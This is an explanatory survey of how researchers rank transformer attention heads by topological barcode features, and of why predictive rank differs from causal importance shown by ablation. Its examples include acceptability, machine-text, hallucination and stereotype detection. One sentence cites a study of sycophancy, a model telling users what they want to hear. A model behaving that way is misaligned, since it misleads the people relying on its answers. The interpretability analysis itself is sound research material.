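# Predictive versus causal importance of attention heads ranked by topological features

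## What does it mean for a head's barcode to predict a label, and for the head to matter?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, moves information between the words of a text through components called attention heads. For each text, every head produces a table of weights that shows how much each word draws on each other word. In 2021 researchers began to treat these tables as graphs and describe them with persistent homology, a method from topology that tracks how the connected pieces and loops of a shape appear and disappear as the scale changes. The result for one head is a barcode, a list of intervals. Simple classifiers that receive only barcodes and related graph measurements can often correctly predict whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a machine wrote a text, or whether a chatbot's answer strays from its source document.

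Several groups have ranked heads by how useful their barcodes are, and they tend to describe the top-ranked heads in terms that suggest the heads contribute to the model's own behaviour. Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, describe topology as helpful for "identifying heads with linguistic functions". Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, call their best heads "hallucination-aware". The ranking only shows that these heads' barcodes are useful to an outside observer.

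### One attention head, step by step

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the now common picture of a residual stream, in which each token has a running state, and every component of the model takes that state as input and adds its result back to it. After the last layer, the state is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers added. A final matrix turns that sum into logits, one raw score for each token the model could output.

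Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and feedforward networks process each token separately. Most of the topological work uses BERT, an early and much-studied transformer whose base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total.

Write X for the matrix whose rows are the current vectors of the n tokens. A head has four learned matrices. Three of them turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value: Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V. To find how much token i should draw on token j, the head takes the dot product of i's query with j's key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and divides it by √d, where d is the length of these vectors. The division keeps the numbers in a manageable range. A function called softmax then converts each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. These weights form the attention pattern A. With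 them the head computes, for each token, a weighted average of the value vectors, and the fourth matrix, W_O, projects that average back to the width of the residual stream:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{head output} = A\,V\,W_O$$

A token in BERT can attend to tokens on either side, but in models that generate text from left to right, it can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every entry of A above the diagonal is zero.

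Each attention head makes a well-defined contribution to its layer's output, provided that contribution is taken before the heads are summed. Software usually joins the weighted averages of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's weighted average by its own block of the matrix and adding the products. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, points out that a head-sized slice of the layer's finished output is a mixture of all the heads.

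Elhage and colleagues also stress that a head does two separable things. The pattern A determines which tokens the head takes information from, while the matrices W_V and W_O determine what information it takes and what it writes at the destination. A barcode depends only on A. Suppose that all the tokens in some text have the same value vector v. Each row of A sums to 1, so every weighted average equals v, and the head adds the same vector vW_O at every position whatever its attention pattern. None of the structure in the pattern would then reach the rest of the model.

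### From attention pattern to barcode

Take four tokens a, b, c and d, and a head with this attention pattern:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| **b** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| **c** | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| **d** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

An attention head gives each pair of tokens two weights, one in each direction, but an undirected graph has only one edge between them. Cherniavskii and colleagues keep the larger weight and subtract it from 1, so that strong attention becomes a short distance. If token a puts 0.90 of its attention on token b, and b puts 0.20 on a, the distance between them is 1 − 0.90 = 0.1. The attention graph consists of the tokens and the distance between every pair.

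Which edges should count? Any fixed cut-off would be arbitrary, and a small change to it can alter the graph a good deal. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, the first to apply persistent homology to attention, gave this as their reason for using it: the method runs through all the cut-offs. One starts with the bare tokens and lets the edges in from the shortest to the longest. The growing family of graphs is a filtration. (Kushnareva and colleagues run theirs in the opposite direction, deleting weak edges as the threshold rises, and follow the same changes in reverse.)

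| Edge | Larger weight | Distance | Effect when the edge enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 0.90 | 0.1 | joins a and b |
| b–c | 0.60 | 0.4 | joins c to a and b |
| c–d | 0.50 | 0.5 | joins d; the graph is now in one piece |
| a–c | 0.30 | 0.7 | closes the loop a–b–c |
| a–d | 0.10 | 0.9 | closes another loop |
| b–d | 0.10 | 0.9 | closes another loop |

The barcode has a part for each kind of feature, and H0 is the part for connected components, the separate pieces of the graph. At distance 0, each of the four tokens is its own component. A component "dies" when an edge joins it to another, which happens here at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The H0 bars therefore have those lengths, with sum 1.0 and mean 0.333. One component never dies, and researchers leave out its infinite bar.

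The H1 part of the barcode describes loops. In a filtration that contains only edges, the loops in the four-token example are born at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9 and never die. *The Topological BERT* (Perez and Reinauer, 2022) calls this the "Ordinary" filtration and sets every such death to 1.0 for computation, which would give bars of length 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The paper also tries a filtration that fills in a triangle as soon as its three edges are present, which ends the loop around it. Each loop in the example would then die at the distance at which it was born, and the H1 barcode would be empty. A claim about a head's loops is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which filtration was used.

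The lengths of the finite H0 bars are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all the tokens without forming a loop. Kruskal's algorithm (1956) finds this tree by going through the edges from shortest to longest and keeping an edge only if it joins two pieces that are still separate. The filtration adds edges in the same order, and a component dies at exactly the edges that Kruskal's algorithm keeps. Every other edge connects tokens already in the same piece and closes a loop. With n tokens there are thus n − 1 finite H0 bars, which here correspond to the edges a–b, b–c and c–d. In terms of attention, the mean bar length is 1 minus the mean weight along the tree with the largest total weight, here 1 − (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.50)/3 = 0.333.

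The barcode leaves out much of the attention pattern, including which tokens each bar belongs to and which of two tokens attended to the other. If b moved half of its attention on a to itself, so that its row became (0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.10), the barcode would not change. The barcode also depends on the rule for merging the two weights. AlMarri (2026), in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, averages them instead of taking the larger. In the example, this gives bars of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.65, and c and d join before b and c. AlMarri proves that under averaging one can add a circular flow of attention around three tokens without changing any H0 bar.

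The barcode still reveals the length of the text. Dividing the sum of the bar lengths by their mean gives n − 1, as AlMarri notes (1.0/0.333 = 3 in the example), so the token count can be recovered from any feature set that contains both numbers. A classifier that can compute this ratio could exploit differences in sentence length without using any grammatical information, although the linear classifier in AlMarri's experiment cannot compute it directly.

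Longer texts have more bars, so researchers summarize each barcode with a fixed set of features, such as the sum, mean, variance and entropy of the bar lengths. AlMarri computes ten features per head, or 1,440 per sentence for BERT's 144 heads. Bazarova and colleagues use only one per head, which they compute by dividing the tokens into the prompt and the model's response, setting all distances within the prompt to zero and adding up the lengths of the H0 bars. They prove that this sum equals the length of the shortest set of edges that connects the response to the prompt, and they expect it to be larger when the response contains material that the prompt does not support.

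### Predictive importance

A topological classifier is a separate, usually small, program. Researchers run the language model on labelled texts, save the attention patterns, compute barcode features and fit the classifier to predict the labels from them. The predictive importance of a head is how much its barcode features help that prediction. If Perf(S) stands for the classifier's performance when it receives the features of a set S of heads, and H is the set of all heads, one simple version is

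$$\text{predictive importance of } h = \mathrm{Perf}(H) - \mathrm{Perf}(H \setminus \{h\})$$

Published rankings mostly use other scores, such as gradients or differences between class averages, but all of them measure how strongly some property of the attention pattern is associated with the label. The result depends on the dataset, the features, the classifier and the other heads available. Computing these scores does not change the language model, and removing a head's barcode changes only the classifier's input.

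Barcode features can predict a label well. Kushnareva and colleagues computed them from a pretrained BERT with frozen weights, then fitted a logistic regression to distinguish human web text from text generated by the language model GPT-2. The classifier reached 84.2% accuracy on a balanced test set, compared with 88.7% for a BERT trained in full on the task. The sum of the H0 bars alone gave 82%.

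Cherniavskii and colleagues predicted acceptability, that is, whether linguists had marked a sentence as well formed. They scored predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for a useless classifier and 1 for a perfect one. A linear classifier on frozen BERT's summary vector for the sentence scored 0.037 on in-domain English sentences, compared with 0.338 for the heads' mean H0 bars and 0.420 for a larger set of topological features. The label was therefore much easier to predict from the attention patterns than from the summary vector. But a label that shows up in the patterns and hardly at all in the summary vector may be one that the model never uses.

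### Causal importance and the target behaviour

The causal importance of a head is how much a stated behaviour of the model changes when someone intervenes on the head. The simplest intervention is ablation, which *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reduces to three moves: remove a head, measure the change in performance, and infer how necessary the head was. Let m(x) be the target behaviour on input x, for example the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Then

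$$\text{causal importance of } h = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,m(x) - m(x \mid \text{output of } h \text{ replaced})\,\big]$$

where the replacement may be zero, an average or a value from another input. This quantity takes in everything the barcode leaves out: the value vectors, W_O, and whatever the later layers do with the result.

The definition needs m because no head is causally important in general; its importance depends on the task and how the task is scored. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, Huang selected five whose removal hurt a simple copying task. On fresh examples, zeroing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. On an unrelated addition task, the same heads had an average effect of about 0.27. If Huang had measured accuracy on the additions instead, no ablation could have lowered it, because GPT-2 small gets none of those sums right even with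 every head intact.

A barcode study does not need to choose a target behaviour, and often no obvious one exists. Frozen BERT fills in missing words. It has no output for "a machine wrote this" or "this sentence is unacceptable", and the labels in both experiments came from outside the model. *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps* (Snopov and Golubinsky, 2024) used the attention of a BERT model trained on source code to predict, with 65% accuracy, whether pieces of C code contain security flaws. That model was not trained to judge whether a program is safe. One would have to specify which of its behaviours could change before asking whether one of its heads "matters for vulnerability".

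Sometimes a model output can reasonably substitute for the label. For grammaticality in a model that predicts words, it could be the probability of *are* relative to *is* after *The keys to the cabinet*. For hallucination, it could be the probability of a word that the source document supports relative to one that it does not. These substitutes are narrower than the original labels, so a head might affect one of them without affecting anything else the label covers.

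The match is closest when researchers have fine-tuned the model on the same label, as Perez and Reinauer did with BERT. Such a model outputs a prediction of acceptability, and its logit is an obvious target. Even then, the topological classifier learns from the linguists' labels rather than the model's predictions, and the two differ wherever the model is wrong.

### Does one ranking imply the other?

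A head that ranks high on predictive importance need not rank high on causal importance for a related target behaviour. The barcode of the head with identical value vectors could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences perfectly, and the head's output would still carry none of that difference. How often the two rankings agree in trained models is an empirical question, as is whether a high predictive rank is at least a good reason to test a head.

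Huang sorts claims about model components into five levels, in ascending order: correlation, decodability (one can read the information off the component), an effect under intervention, a specific causal contribution, and a role in a known mechanism. A topological ranking belongs at the second level, decodability. Perez and Reinauer hypothesize that a high-scoring head is more relevant to the topological classifier and contains more information about sentence structure for the task, which is a claim only about decodability. AlMarri likewise holds that predictive performance and faithfulness to the model's workings need separate assessment, and did not evaluate causal importance.

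Work outside topology has already found that heads with similarly concentrated attention can differ greatly in causal importance. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers. On one test problem, two heads in the model's first layer had about equally concentrated attention, with normalised entropies of 0.22 (0 would mean all weight on a single item). Ablating one of them on that problem had roughly five times the effect of ablating any other head in any layer, while ablating the other did almost nothing. Concentration is a much cruder summary than a barcode, but both are computed from the attention pattern alone.

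A head can also score well without being necessary for the model's performance. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranks the heads of Geneformer, a transformer for gene-activity data, by how well their attention recovers known regulatory links between genes. Removing up to 50 of the top heads caused no significant loss of performance, while removing random heads did. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, reports the opposite case, a head that the study's attention measurements missed and only ablation revealed.

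Both kinds of importance come in degrees, so any line between "high" and "low" is a convenience. With a line drawn, a head falls into one of four cells:

| | **High causal importance** | **Low causal importance** |
|---|---|---|
| **High predictive importance** | The barcode goes with the label and the model uses the head's output for the target behaviour; this is what people hope a ranking has found. | The barcode goes with the label, but changing the head's output barely moves the target behaviour, as with the Geneformer heads. |
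| **Low predictive importance** | The model depends on the head, but its attention pattern gives little sign of it, as with the sycophancy head. | The head adds little to the classifier, and intervening on it alone has little effect on the target behaviour. |

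## How are heads ranked by their topological features?

To rank heads, researchers have to reduce each head's barcodes across a whole dataset to one number. Some correlate the features with the label or measure how much each feature changes a classifier's prediction. Others classify text using only one head's barcodes, or directly compare the barcodes of two classes of text. A head can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

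### Probing each head separately

Most later studies start from the features that Kushnareva and colleagues introduced for detecting machine-written text. These include summaries of barcodes, counts of the edges, connected components and cycles in each head's attention graph at several fixed thresholds, and the distance between the attention pattern and simple templates, such as every token attending to the one before it. A logistic regression on all these features from BERT's heads detected GPT-2's imitations of web text with 87.7% accuracy, one percentage point below a fully trained BERT. Accuracy was much lower on product reviews from a larger GPT-2 (61.1%) and on news articles from another generator, GROVER (63.6%), though the fully trained BERT did slightly worse on both.

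They did not rank heads for this task. For each head, they trained one classifier on the head's intermediate output and another on its topological features to predict two other properties, sentence length and syntax tree depth. Tree depth was easiest to predict from the outputs of heads in layers 1 to 5, but from the barcode features of heads in layers 5 to 9. Sentence length could be predicted from the outputs of most heads, especially in layers 1 to 8, but from the topological features only in layer 1 and in a few heads in higher layers.

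Both maps are purely predictive, but different heads stand out in each. A ranking by barcodes can therefore differ even from a ranking by how much information each head's output carries, and that output is all the rest of the model receives from the head.

### The largest correlation with the label

Cherniavskii and colleagues offer the simplest ranking rule in a discussion of computing costs. Write f_{h,j} for the j-th topological feature of head h across the training sentences, and y for the acceptability labels. The score of a head is its best single correlation:

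$$s(h) = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}(f_{h,j},\, y)$$

They then train a linear classifier on the features of only the N highest-scoring heads and test it on CoLA, a collection of 10,657 sentences from linguistics publications with the original authors' acceptability judgements. With fewer than 40 of BERT's 144 heads, the classifier reached what they call satisfactory scores. They conclude that leaving out the other heads can save computation, which is what the experiment tested.

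The rule scores each head separately. If one head scores high, another with nearly identical attention patterns does too, although it adds almost nothing once the classifier has the first. A head whose features help only in combination with another head's gets a low score. Because the rule takes the maximum over a head's features, a single well-correlated feature is enough for a high score, whatever the rest of the head's barcode looks like.

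### Shapley values

A score that takes the other features into account has to start from the trained classifier. Perez and Reinauer use its gradients. Cherniavskii and colleagues use Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Each player receives the average of what they add to the team, taken over all the orders in which the players could have joined. Here the players are the classifier's inputs, and the winnings are its output on one sentence. If F is the set of inputs and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known, the share of input i is

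$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

For a linear classifier with independent inputs, this simplifies to the input's weight times the input's value minus its average. If an input has weight 2 and is 0.5 above its average on some sentence, it raises the classifier's score by 1.

The features of different heads overlap heavily, so it is hard to tell how much each head contributes. Cherniavskii and colleagues therefore first compressed the features into 100 principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the original features. They did this for a BERT they had fine-tuned to judge acceptability, and the compression lowered the Matthews correlation on in-domain sentences from 0.725 to 0.632.

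The most important component had an average absolute Shapley value of 3.179, against 0.601 for the next, and a classifier that used it alone still reached 0.609. It consists mainly of simple graph measurements, such as the number of edges and connected components, from heads in the last layer, which fine-tuning affects most according to Cherniavskii and colleagues. Another of the six most important components, with a value of 0.274, is the number of tokens in the sentence, so the classifier relied partly on sentence length, which is not a property of any particular head.

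This procedure ranks components, so relating the ranking to heads requires checking which heads' features have large weights in a component. The leading component mixes many heads from the last layer, so the result is much stronger evidence about that layer as a group than about any single head in it.

Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices*, apply Shapley values to individual features and change the label. They want to know when a fine-tuned BERT is likely to be wrong. A small auxiliary network receives topological features and outputs a confidence s between 0 and 1. During training, BERT's predicted probabilities p are blended with the true answer y:

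$$p' = s\,p + (1-s)\,y$$

Lowering the confidence s brings p′ closer to the right answer but increases the penalty −λ log s, so the network does best by lowering s only where BERT tends to be wrong. To test the confidence scores, they discard the sentences with the lowest scores and measure how quickly accuracy rises on the rest. On English acceptability, the area between the accuracy curve and the baseline was 0.087 when they chose features by Shapley value and 0.079 when they averaged each feature over all heads. Perfect knowledge of BERT's errors would have given 0.124.

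The label here depends on what BERT predicts, so it is closer to the model's behaviour than the labels in the other studies. A head whose barcode is associated with errors might be causing them, or its attention might just look different on difficult sentences.

Kostenok and colleagues report that last-layer features were the most important, and suggest fine-tuning as the reason. But they plot only one ranking, which is for the number of vertices in the attention graph. If every token counts as a vertex, all 144 heads have the same number of vertices on any given sentence. The network would then have received 144 copies of one input, and the differences in Shapley value between heads would only reflect how training happened to spread the weight among the copies, not how attention works in the last layer.

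### One head as the whole classifier

Heads can also be scored without a trained classifier. Cherniavskii and colleagues try this on BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs, or sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. For example, *Whose hat should Tonya wear?* is acceptable, and *Whose should Tonya wear hat?* is not. The benchmark has 67 types of pair, with 1,000 pairs of each, and covers 12 grammatical phenomena.

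They run both sentences through a frozen model, compute the mean H0 bar length (H0M) of one head for each, and predict that the sentence with the shorter bars is the acceptable one. In terms of attention, this is the sentence whose tokens have the stronger links along the maximum spanning tree. The head's score is the share of pairs for which the prediction is right:

$$\mathrm{acc}(h) = \Pr\big[\,\mathrm{H0M}_h(\text{acceptable}) < \mathrm{H0M}_h(\text{unacceptable})\,\big]$$

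Guessing would give 50%. The table shows their results for BERT and for RoBERTa, a similar model with the same number of heads. The pair [8; 0] stands for head 0 in layer 8.

| Method | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all 144 heads, H0M | 64.8% | 74.3% |
| Best single head, H0M | 75.4% ([8; 0]) | 81.9% ([11; 10]) |
| Vote of a selected group of heads, H0M | 84.3% | 87.8% |
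| Vote of a selected group of heads, RTD | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| The model's own word probabilities | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| Human annotators | 88.6% | 88.6% |

So one well-chosen BERT head does much better than all of them together, and a selected group of RoBERTa heads matches people.

The second scoring rule is representation topology divergence (RTD). It compares the attention graphs of a pair's two sentences, a and b, token by token as the distance threshold rises in both. A bar begins when an edge in b's graph joins two groups of tokens that the edges common to both graphs have not yet joined. It ends when the common edges join them too. In the paper's example, *Cheryl had trained Tara* and the unacceptable *Cheryl had murmured Tara*, the verb's link appears in the second graph at 0.47 and is present in both at 0.65, which gives a bar of length 0.18. RTD(a, b) is the sum of these lengths and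 measures how much earlier b's tokens join up than a's. The rule predicts that a is acceptable if RTD(a, b) is smaller than RTD(b, a).

This sounds like a different test, but it is nearly the same one. At any threshold, the number of bars in progress is the number of components in the common graph minus the number in b's graph. Adding this up over all thresholds gives

$$\mathrm{RTD}(a,b) = L(a \wedge b) - L(b)$$

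where L is the length of the minimum spanning tree and a∧b is the graph that assigns each pair of tokens the larger of its two distances. The same argument gives RTD(b, a) = L(a∧b) − L(a). The common term cancels when one subtracts, which leaves L(a) − L(b). For two sentences with the same number of tokens, RTD therefore favours the same sentence as the mean bar length.

The full definition of RTD can also produce bars for loops, so the match may not be exact. For BERT, head [8; 0] ranks first under both rules, with 75.4% in both cases. This agreement follows largely from the algebra, so it adds little independent evidence about the head.

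Cherniavskii and colleagues needed labelled data to find these heads. They generated up to 100 new minimal pairs for each of the 67 types, tried every head on them and kept the best. For each head, they also chose between two scoring rules, apparently the two directions of the inequality. If so, a head with consistently longer bars for acceptable sentences could also qualify. To build the groups, they added two heads at a time as long as accuracy improved, and ended up with groups of 9 to 59 heads. They acknowledge that this differs from how BLiMP is usually used, which is to test a model without showing it any labelled pairs.

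The generated pairs did not overlap with the benchmark, so the 75.4% is not just the best of many chance results. The comparison with human annotators is weaker because RoBERTa's lead is 0.3 percentage points and the published figures are the best of five runs.

The comparison with the models' own word probabilities is more relevant to causal importance. One of the 12 phenomena is binding, the rules about which noun a word like *himself* can refer to. RoBERTa's word probabilities favour the acceptable sentence in 77.8% of the binding pairs, while the mean bar length of a single head, [9; 5], identifies it in 90.5%. In at least 12.7% of the pairs, therefore, the head's barcode gives the right answer while the model's probabilities favour the wrong sentence. For these pairs, the barcode contains a distinction that did not determine which sentence the probabilities favoured. The head may still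 influence the probabilities on other pairs, but its accuracy alone cannot show this.

Cherniavskii and colleagues conclude from the best head for each phenomenon that the heads that encode the phenomena lie in the same or nearby layers, and that a single head can perform several linguistic functions. "Encode" is defensible if it means that one can read the distinction off the attention pattern. But "perform" suggests that the model needs the head for the grammar in question, which they did not test.

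### The difference between class averages

Bazarova and colleagues built their hallucination detector, TOHA, for cases in which a language model answers from a text in its prompt. Their score for a head starts from the head's single barcode feature, the length of the shortest set of edges that connects the response to the prompt. They call this length the divergence and the set of edges a spanning forest, in which a response token can also reach the prompt through other response tokens. If R is the set of response tokens, P the set of prompt tokens, and w_e the attention weight on edge e, then

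$$\mathrm{MTop\text{-}Div}(R,P) = \min_{\text{forests } T}\ \sum_{e \in T} (1 - w_e)$$

Suppose the prompt has the tokens p₁ and p₂ and the response has r₁ and r₂. The token r₁ puts 0.6 of its attention on p₁ and 0.3 on p₂, while r₂ puts 0.5 on r₁, 0.2 on p₂ and 0.1 on p₁. The shortest forest attaches r₁ to p₁ at distance 0.4 and r₂ to r₁ at distance 0.5, so the divergence is 0.9. The forest always has one edge per response token, so dividing the divergence by the length of the response gives 1 minus the average attention weight of the edges, which is 0.45 here.

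Call this normalized value d_h(s) for head h and response s. The ranking uses the difference between its averages over hallucinated and grounded responses:

$$\Delta_h = \operatorname*{mean}_{s\,\in\,\text{hallucinated}} d_h(s)\ -\ \operatorname*{mean}_{s\,\in\,\text{grounded}} d_h(s)$$

A head ranks high if its attention links hallucinated responses to the prompt more weakly than it links grounded ones. TOHA sorts the heads by Δ on a small labelled set (100 examples in the main experiments). It then tries the top one, the top two and so on up to ten, and keeps the number that works best on those examples. The hallucination score of a new response is the average of d_h over the chosen heads.

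Because Δ is a raw difference, it ignores how much a head's values vary within each class. For example, a head that averages 0.50 for hallucinated responses and 0.40 for grounded ones, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in each class, has a Δ of 0.10. A second head that averages 0.12 and 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each, has a Δ of only 0.02. TOHA would rank the first head higher, even though the second separates the classes better. If the values are normally distributed, the hallucinated response has the higher value in about 64% of random pairs of one hallucinated and one grounded response for the first head, and in about 92% for the second.

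Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B have 1,024 heads each. When Bazarova and colleagues plotted Δ on one dataset against Δ on another, the same four heads in Mistral and three in Llama stood out across all three datasets they compared. Some other measures of attention, such as entropy, ranked different heads highest on different datasets. The recurrence of the same heads under Δ suggests that the ranking reflects a stable property of these heads and not just noise in 100 examples.

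The measure of detection is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen grounded one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. MS MARCO, CoQA and SQuAD are question-answering datasets, and CNN/DM and XSum are news-summarization datasets.

| Model | MS MARCO | CNN/DM | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
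| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The detector does very well on CoQA and SQuAD and not much better than chance on some of the summaries. Part of the gap may come from the labels. For CoQA and SQuAD, Bazarova and colleagues labelled a response as grounded only if it matched a reference answer exactly, and as hallucinated if it had little overlap with any reference answer and the language model GPT-4o also classified it as wrong. They excluded responses that met neither standard. SQuAD's reference answers are copied from the source text, so the task there is close to telling word-for-word copies from clear mistakes. For XSum, they used GPT-4o's labels alone.

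### Are the hallucination heads copying heads?

If copying explains part of the detector's success, its heads should be involved in copying. Bazarova and colleagues looked into this after noticing that, in their selected heads, hallucinated responses often attend strongly to the first token of the text, and grounded responses less so. This is typical of induction heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes these as heads that attend to individual tokens during copying and make the model more likely to output them. When the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, an induction head's attention tends to fall on the first token.

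The observation does not follow from a high divergence, because the first token belongs to the prompt. A response token that put all its attention there would be at distance 0 from the prompt, which would lower the divergence. The two findings are compatible only if the links to the first token in hallucinated responses are weaker than the links between grounded responses and the prompt, for example to the words they copy.

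Bazarova and colleagues then ranked all heads in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B by their copying scores, following Feucht and colleagues. Many of the heads that TOHA selected in at least 20% of runs were also among their model's 25 strongest copying heads. They also averaged the divergence over the four strongest copying heads, without using labelled examples. For Llama this worked almost as well as the full method, with AUROC falling from 0.90 to 0.89 on CoQA and from 0.65 to 0.62 on MS MARCO. For Mistral it fell further, from 0.89 to 0.77 on CoQA and from 0.76 to 0.66 on MS MARCO.

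When Feucht and colleagues ablated token-level induction heads, which copy text, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. They chose these heads for copying, without regard to TOHA's ranking, but their result makes it plausible that some of TOHA's heads affect whether a response repeats its source word for word. The result doesn't show whether these heads also affect how often a model hallucinates, because a faithful paraphrase is not a hallucination.

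In the "Ablation Studies" section of the TOHA paper, Bazarova and colleagues varied only the detector. For example, they changed the number of heads and the number of labelled examples, and tried the detector without its rule that sets distances within the prompt to zero. Without that rule, the AUROC on MS MARCO fell below 0.4, which is worse than guessing. They did not remove or alter any head in a language model. They use "hallucination-aware" to describe heads whose divergence separates the two classes, but they did not measure how those heads affect the model's answers.

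### The spread of barcodes within a class

*Augmenting Bias Detection in LLMs Using Topological Data Analysis* (Varadarajan and Songdechakraiwut, 2025) makes a more direct causal claim. It presents its method as a way to find which heads in GPT-2 "contribute to the misrepresentation of identity groups". It uses 2,123 examples from StereoSet, a benchmark for stereotypes. Each example starts with a sentence that mentions a group and offers three continuations: a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and an irrelevant sentence.

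The score compares how much a head's barcodes vary within each kind of continuation. It uses a Wasserstein distance between barcodes, which is easy to compute here because each H0 bar corresponds to one number. Edges are removed from weakest to strongest, and the number is the attention weight at which a piece of the graph splits off. For two texts of the same length, the distance is the average squared difference between their sorted lists of these numbers. For example, the distance between (0.5, 0.6, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.8) is (0.04 + 0 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 0.017. For texts of different lengths, the distance compares the two distributions of values in the same way.

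For each group and head, they compute an average barcode for every kind of continuation and then the mean distance of the individual barcodes from it. These are the variances σ²_S for stereotypes, σ²_A for anti-stereotypes and σ²_I for irrelevant sentences. The Wasserstein bias statistic is

$$S_h = \frac{\sigma^2_A - \sigma^2_S}{\sigma^2_I}$$

A positive value means that the head's barcodes are more alike across stereotypes than across anti-stereotypes. Varadarajan and Songdechakraiwut interpret this as a sign that the model has learned the stereotypes better. But the value could also be positive because the anti-stereotype sentences for some group vary more in length or structure. Their barcodes would then probably vary more too, whatever the model has learned about the group.

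A permutation test estimates how often the statistic S would become more extreme by chance if randomly chosen stereotype barcodes were swapped with anti-stereotype barcodes. There are too many possible swaps to try them all, so the test uses a normal approximation, with the mean and variance of the change derived for each number of swaps. Each head's score is S multiplied by 1 − p, with no p-value cut-off. A head with S = 2 and p = 0.5, which is no evidence against chance, therefore scores 1 and ranks above a head with S = 0.9 and p = 0.01, which scores 0.89.

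For the final ranking, Varadarajan and Songdechakraiwut average the scores for components and loops, take the absolute value, standardize it across heads, and average over all the groups in a category such as gender or race. Some heads stand out as "hot spots" on the resulting heat maps. Because of the absolute value, a hot spot may be a head whose barcodes are more uniform for stereotypes or one whose barcodes are less uniform. They also notice higher scores at the beginning and end of each layer than in the middle, and propose to investigate why. However, this pattern is probably accidental, because the model adds up the outputs of the heads in a layer, and renumbering them would not change what it does.

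Averaged over heads and groups, the statistic was not significantly different from zero. The paper considers this consistent with GPT-2 preferring the stereotype only 52% of the time on StereoSet. This compares overall averages and does not connect any particular head to the model's preferences. The paper lists as a limitation that the metric "is not directly connected to the actual outputs of the model".

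The appendices contain proofs about the permutation test but no intervention on GPT-2. The claim that the hot spots contribute to bias, and the suggestion that debiasing methods could target them, therefore rest on differences in the spread of barcodes. Testing the claim would require ablations like those other researchers have run on heads selected using other bias scores.

### What a high rank supports

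The table gives the strongest statement that each ranking supports about a head near the top, without further experiments.

| Ranking rule | Label | Model | What one can say about a top head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a separate probe for each head (Kushnareva and colleagues) | Sentence length; depth of the syntax tree | Frozen BERT | One can predict the property from this head's topological features alone. |
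| Largest correlation (Cherniavskii and colleagues) | Linguists' acceptability judgements | BERT | At least one of the head's features varies with acceptability in the training sentences. |
| Shapley values of principal components (Cherniavskii and colleagues) | Linguists' acceptability judgements | BERT fine-tuned on acceptability | The head's features have large weights in a component that strongly affects this classifier's output. |
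| Shapley values of single features (Kostenok and colleagues) | Whether BERT's prediction is right | BERT fine-tuned on each task | The confidence network's output depends strongly on a feature of this head. |
| Accuracy on minimal pairs (Cherniavskii and colleagues) | Which of two sentences is acceptable | Frozen BERT and RoBERTa | The head's barcodes usually differ in a consistent direction between acceptable and unacceptable sentences. |
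| Difference of class means (Bazarova and colleagues) | Hallucinated or grounded response | Five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters | On average, the head's attention links hallucinated responses to the prompt more weakly than grounded ones. |
| Wasserstein bias statistic (Varadarajan and Songdechakraiwut) | Stereotype or anti-stereotype | GPT-2 | The head's barcodes vary more within one kind of continuation than within the other. |

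## Does the classifier need its top-ranked heads?

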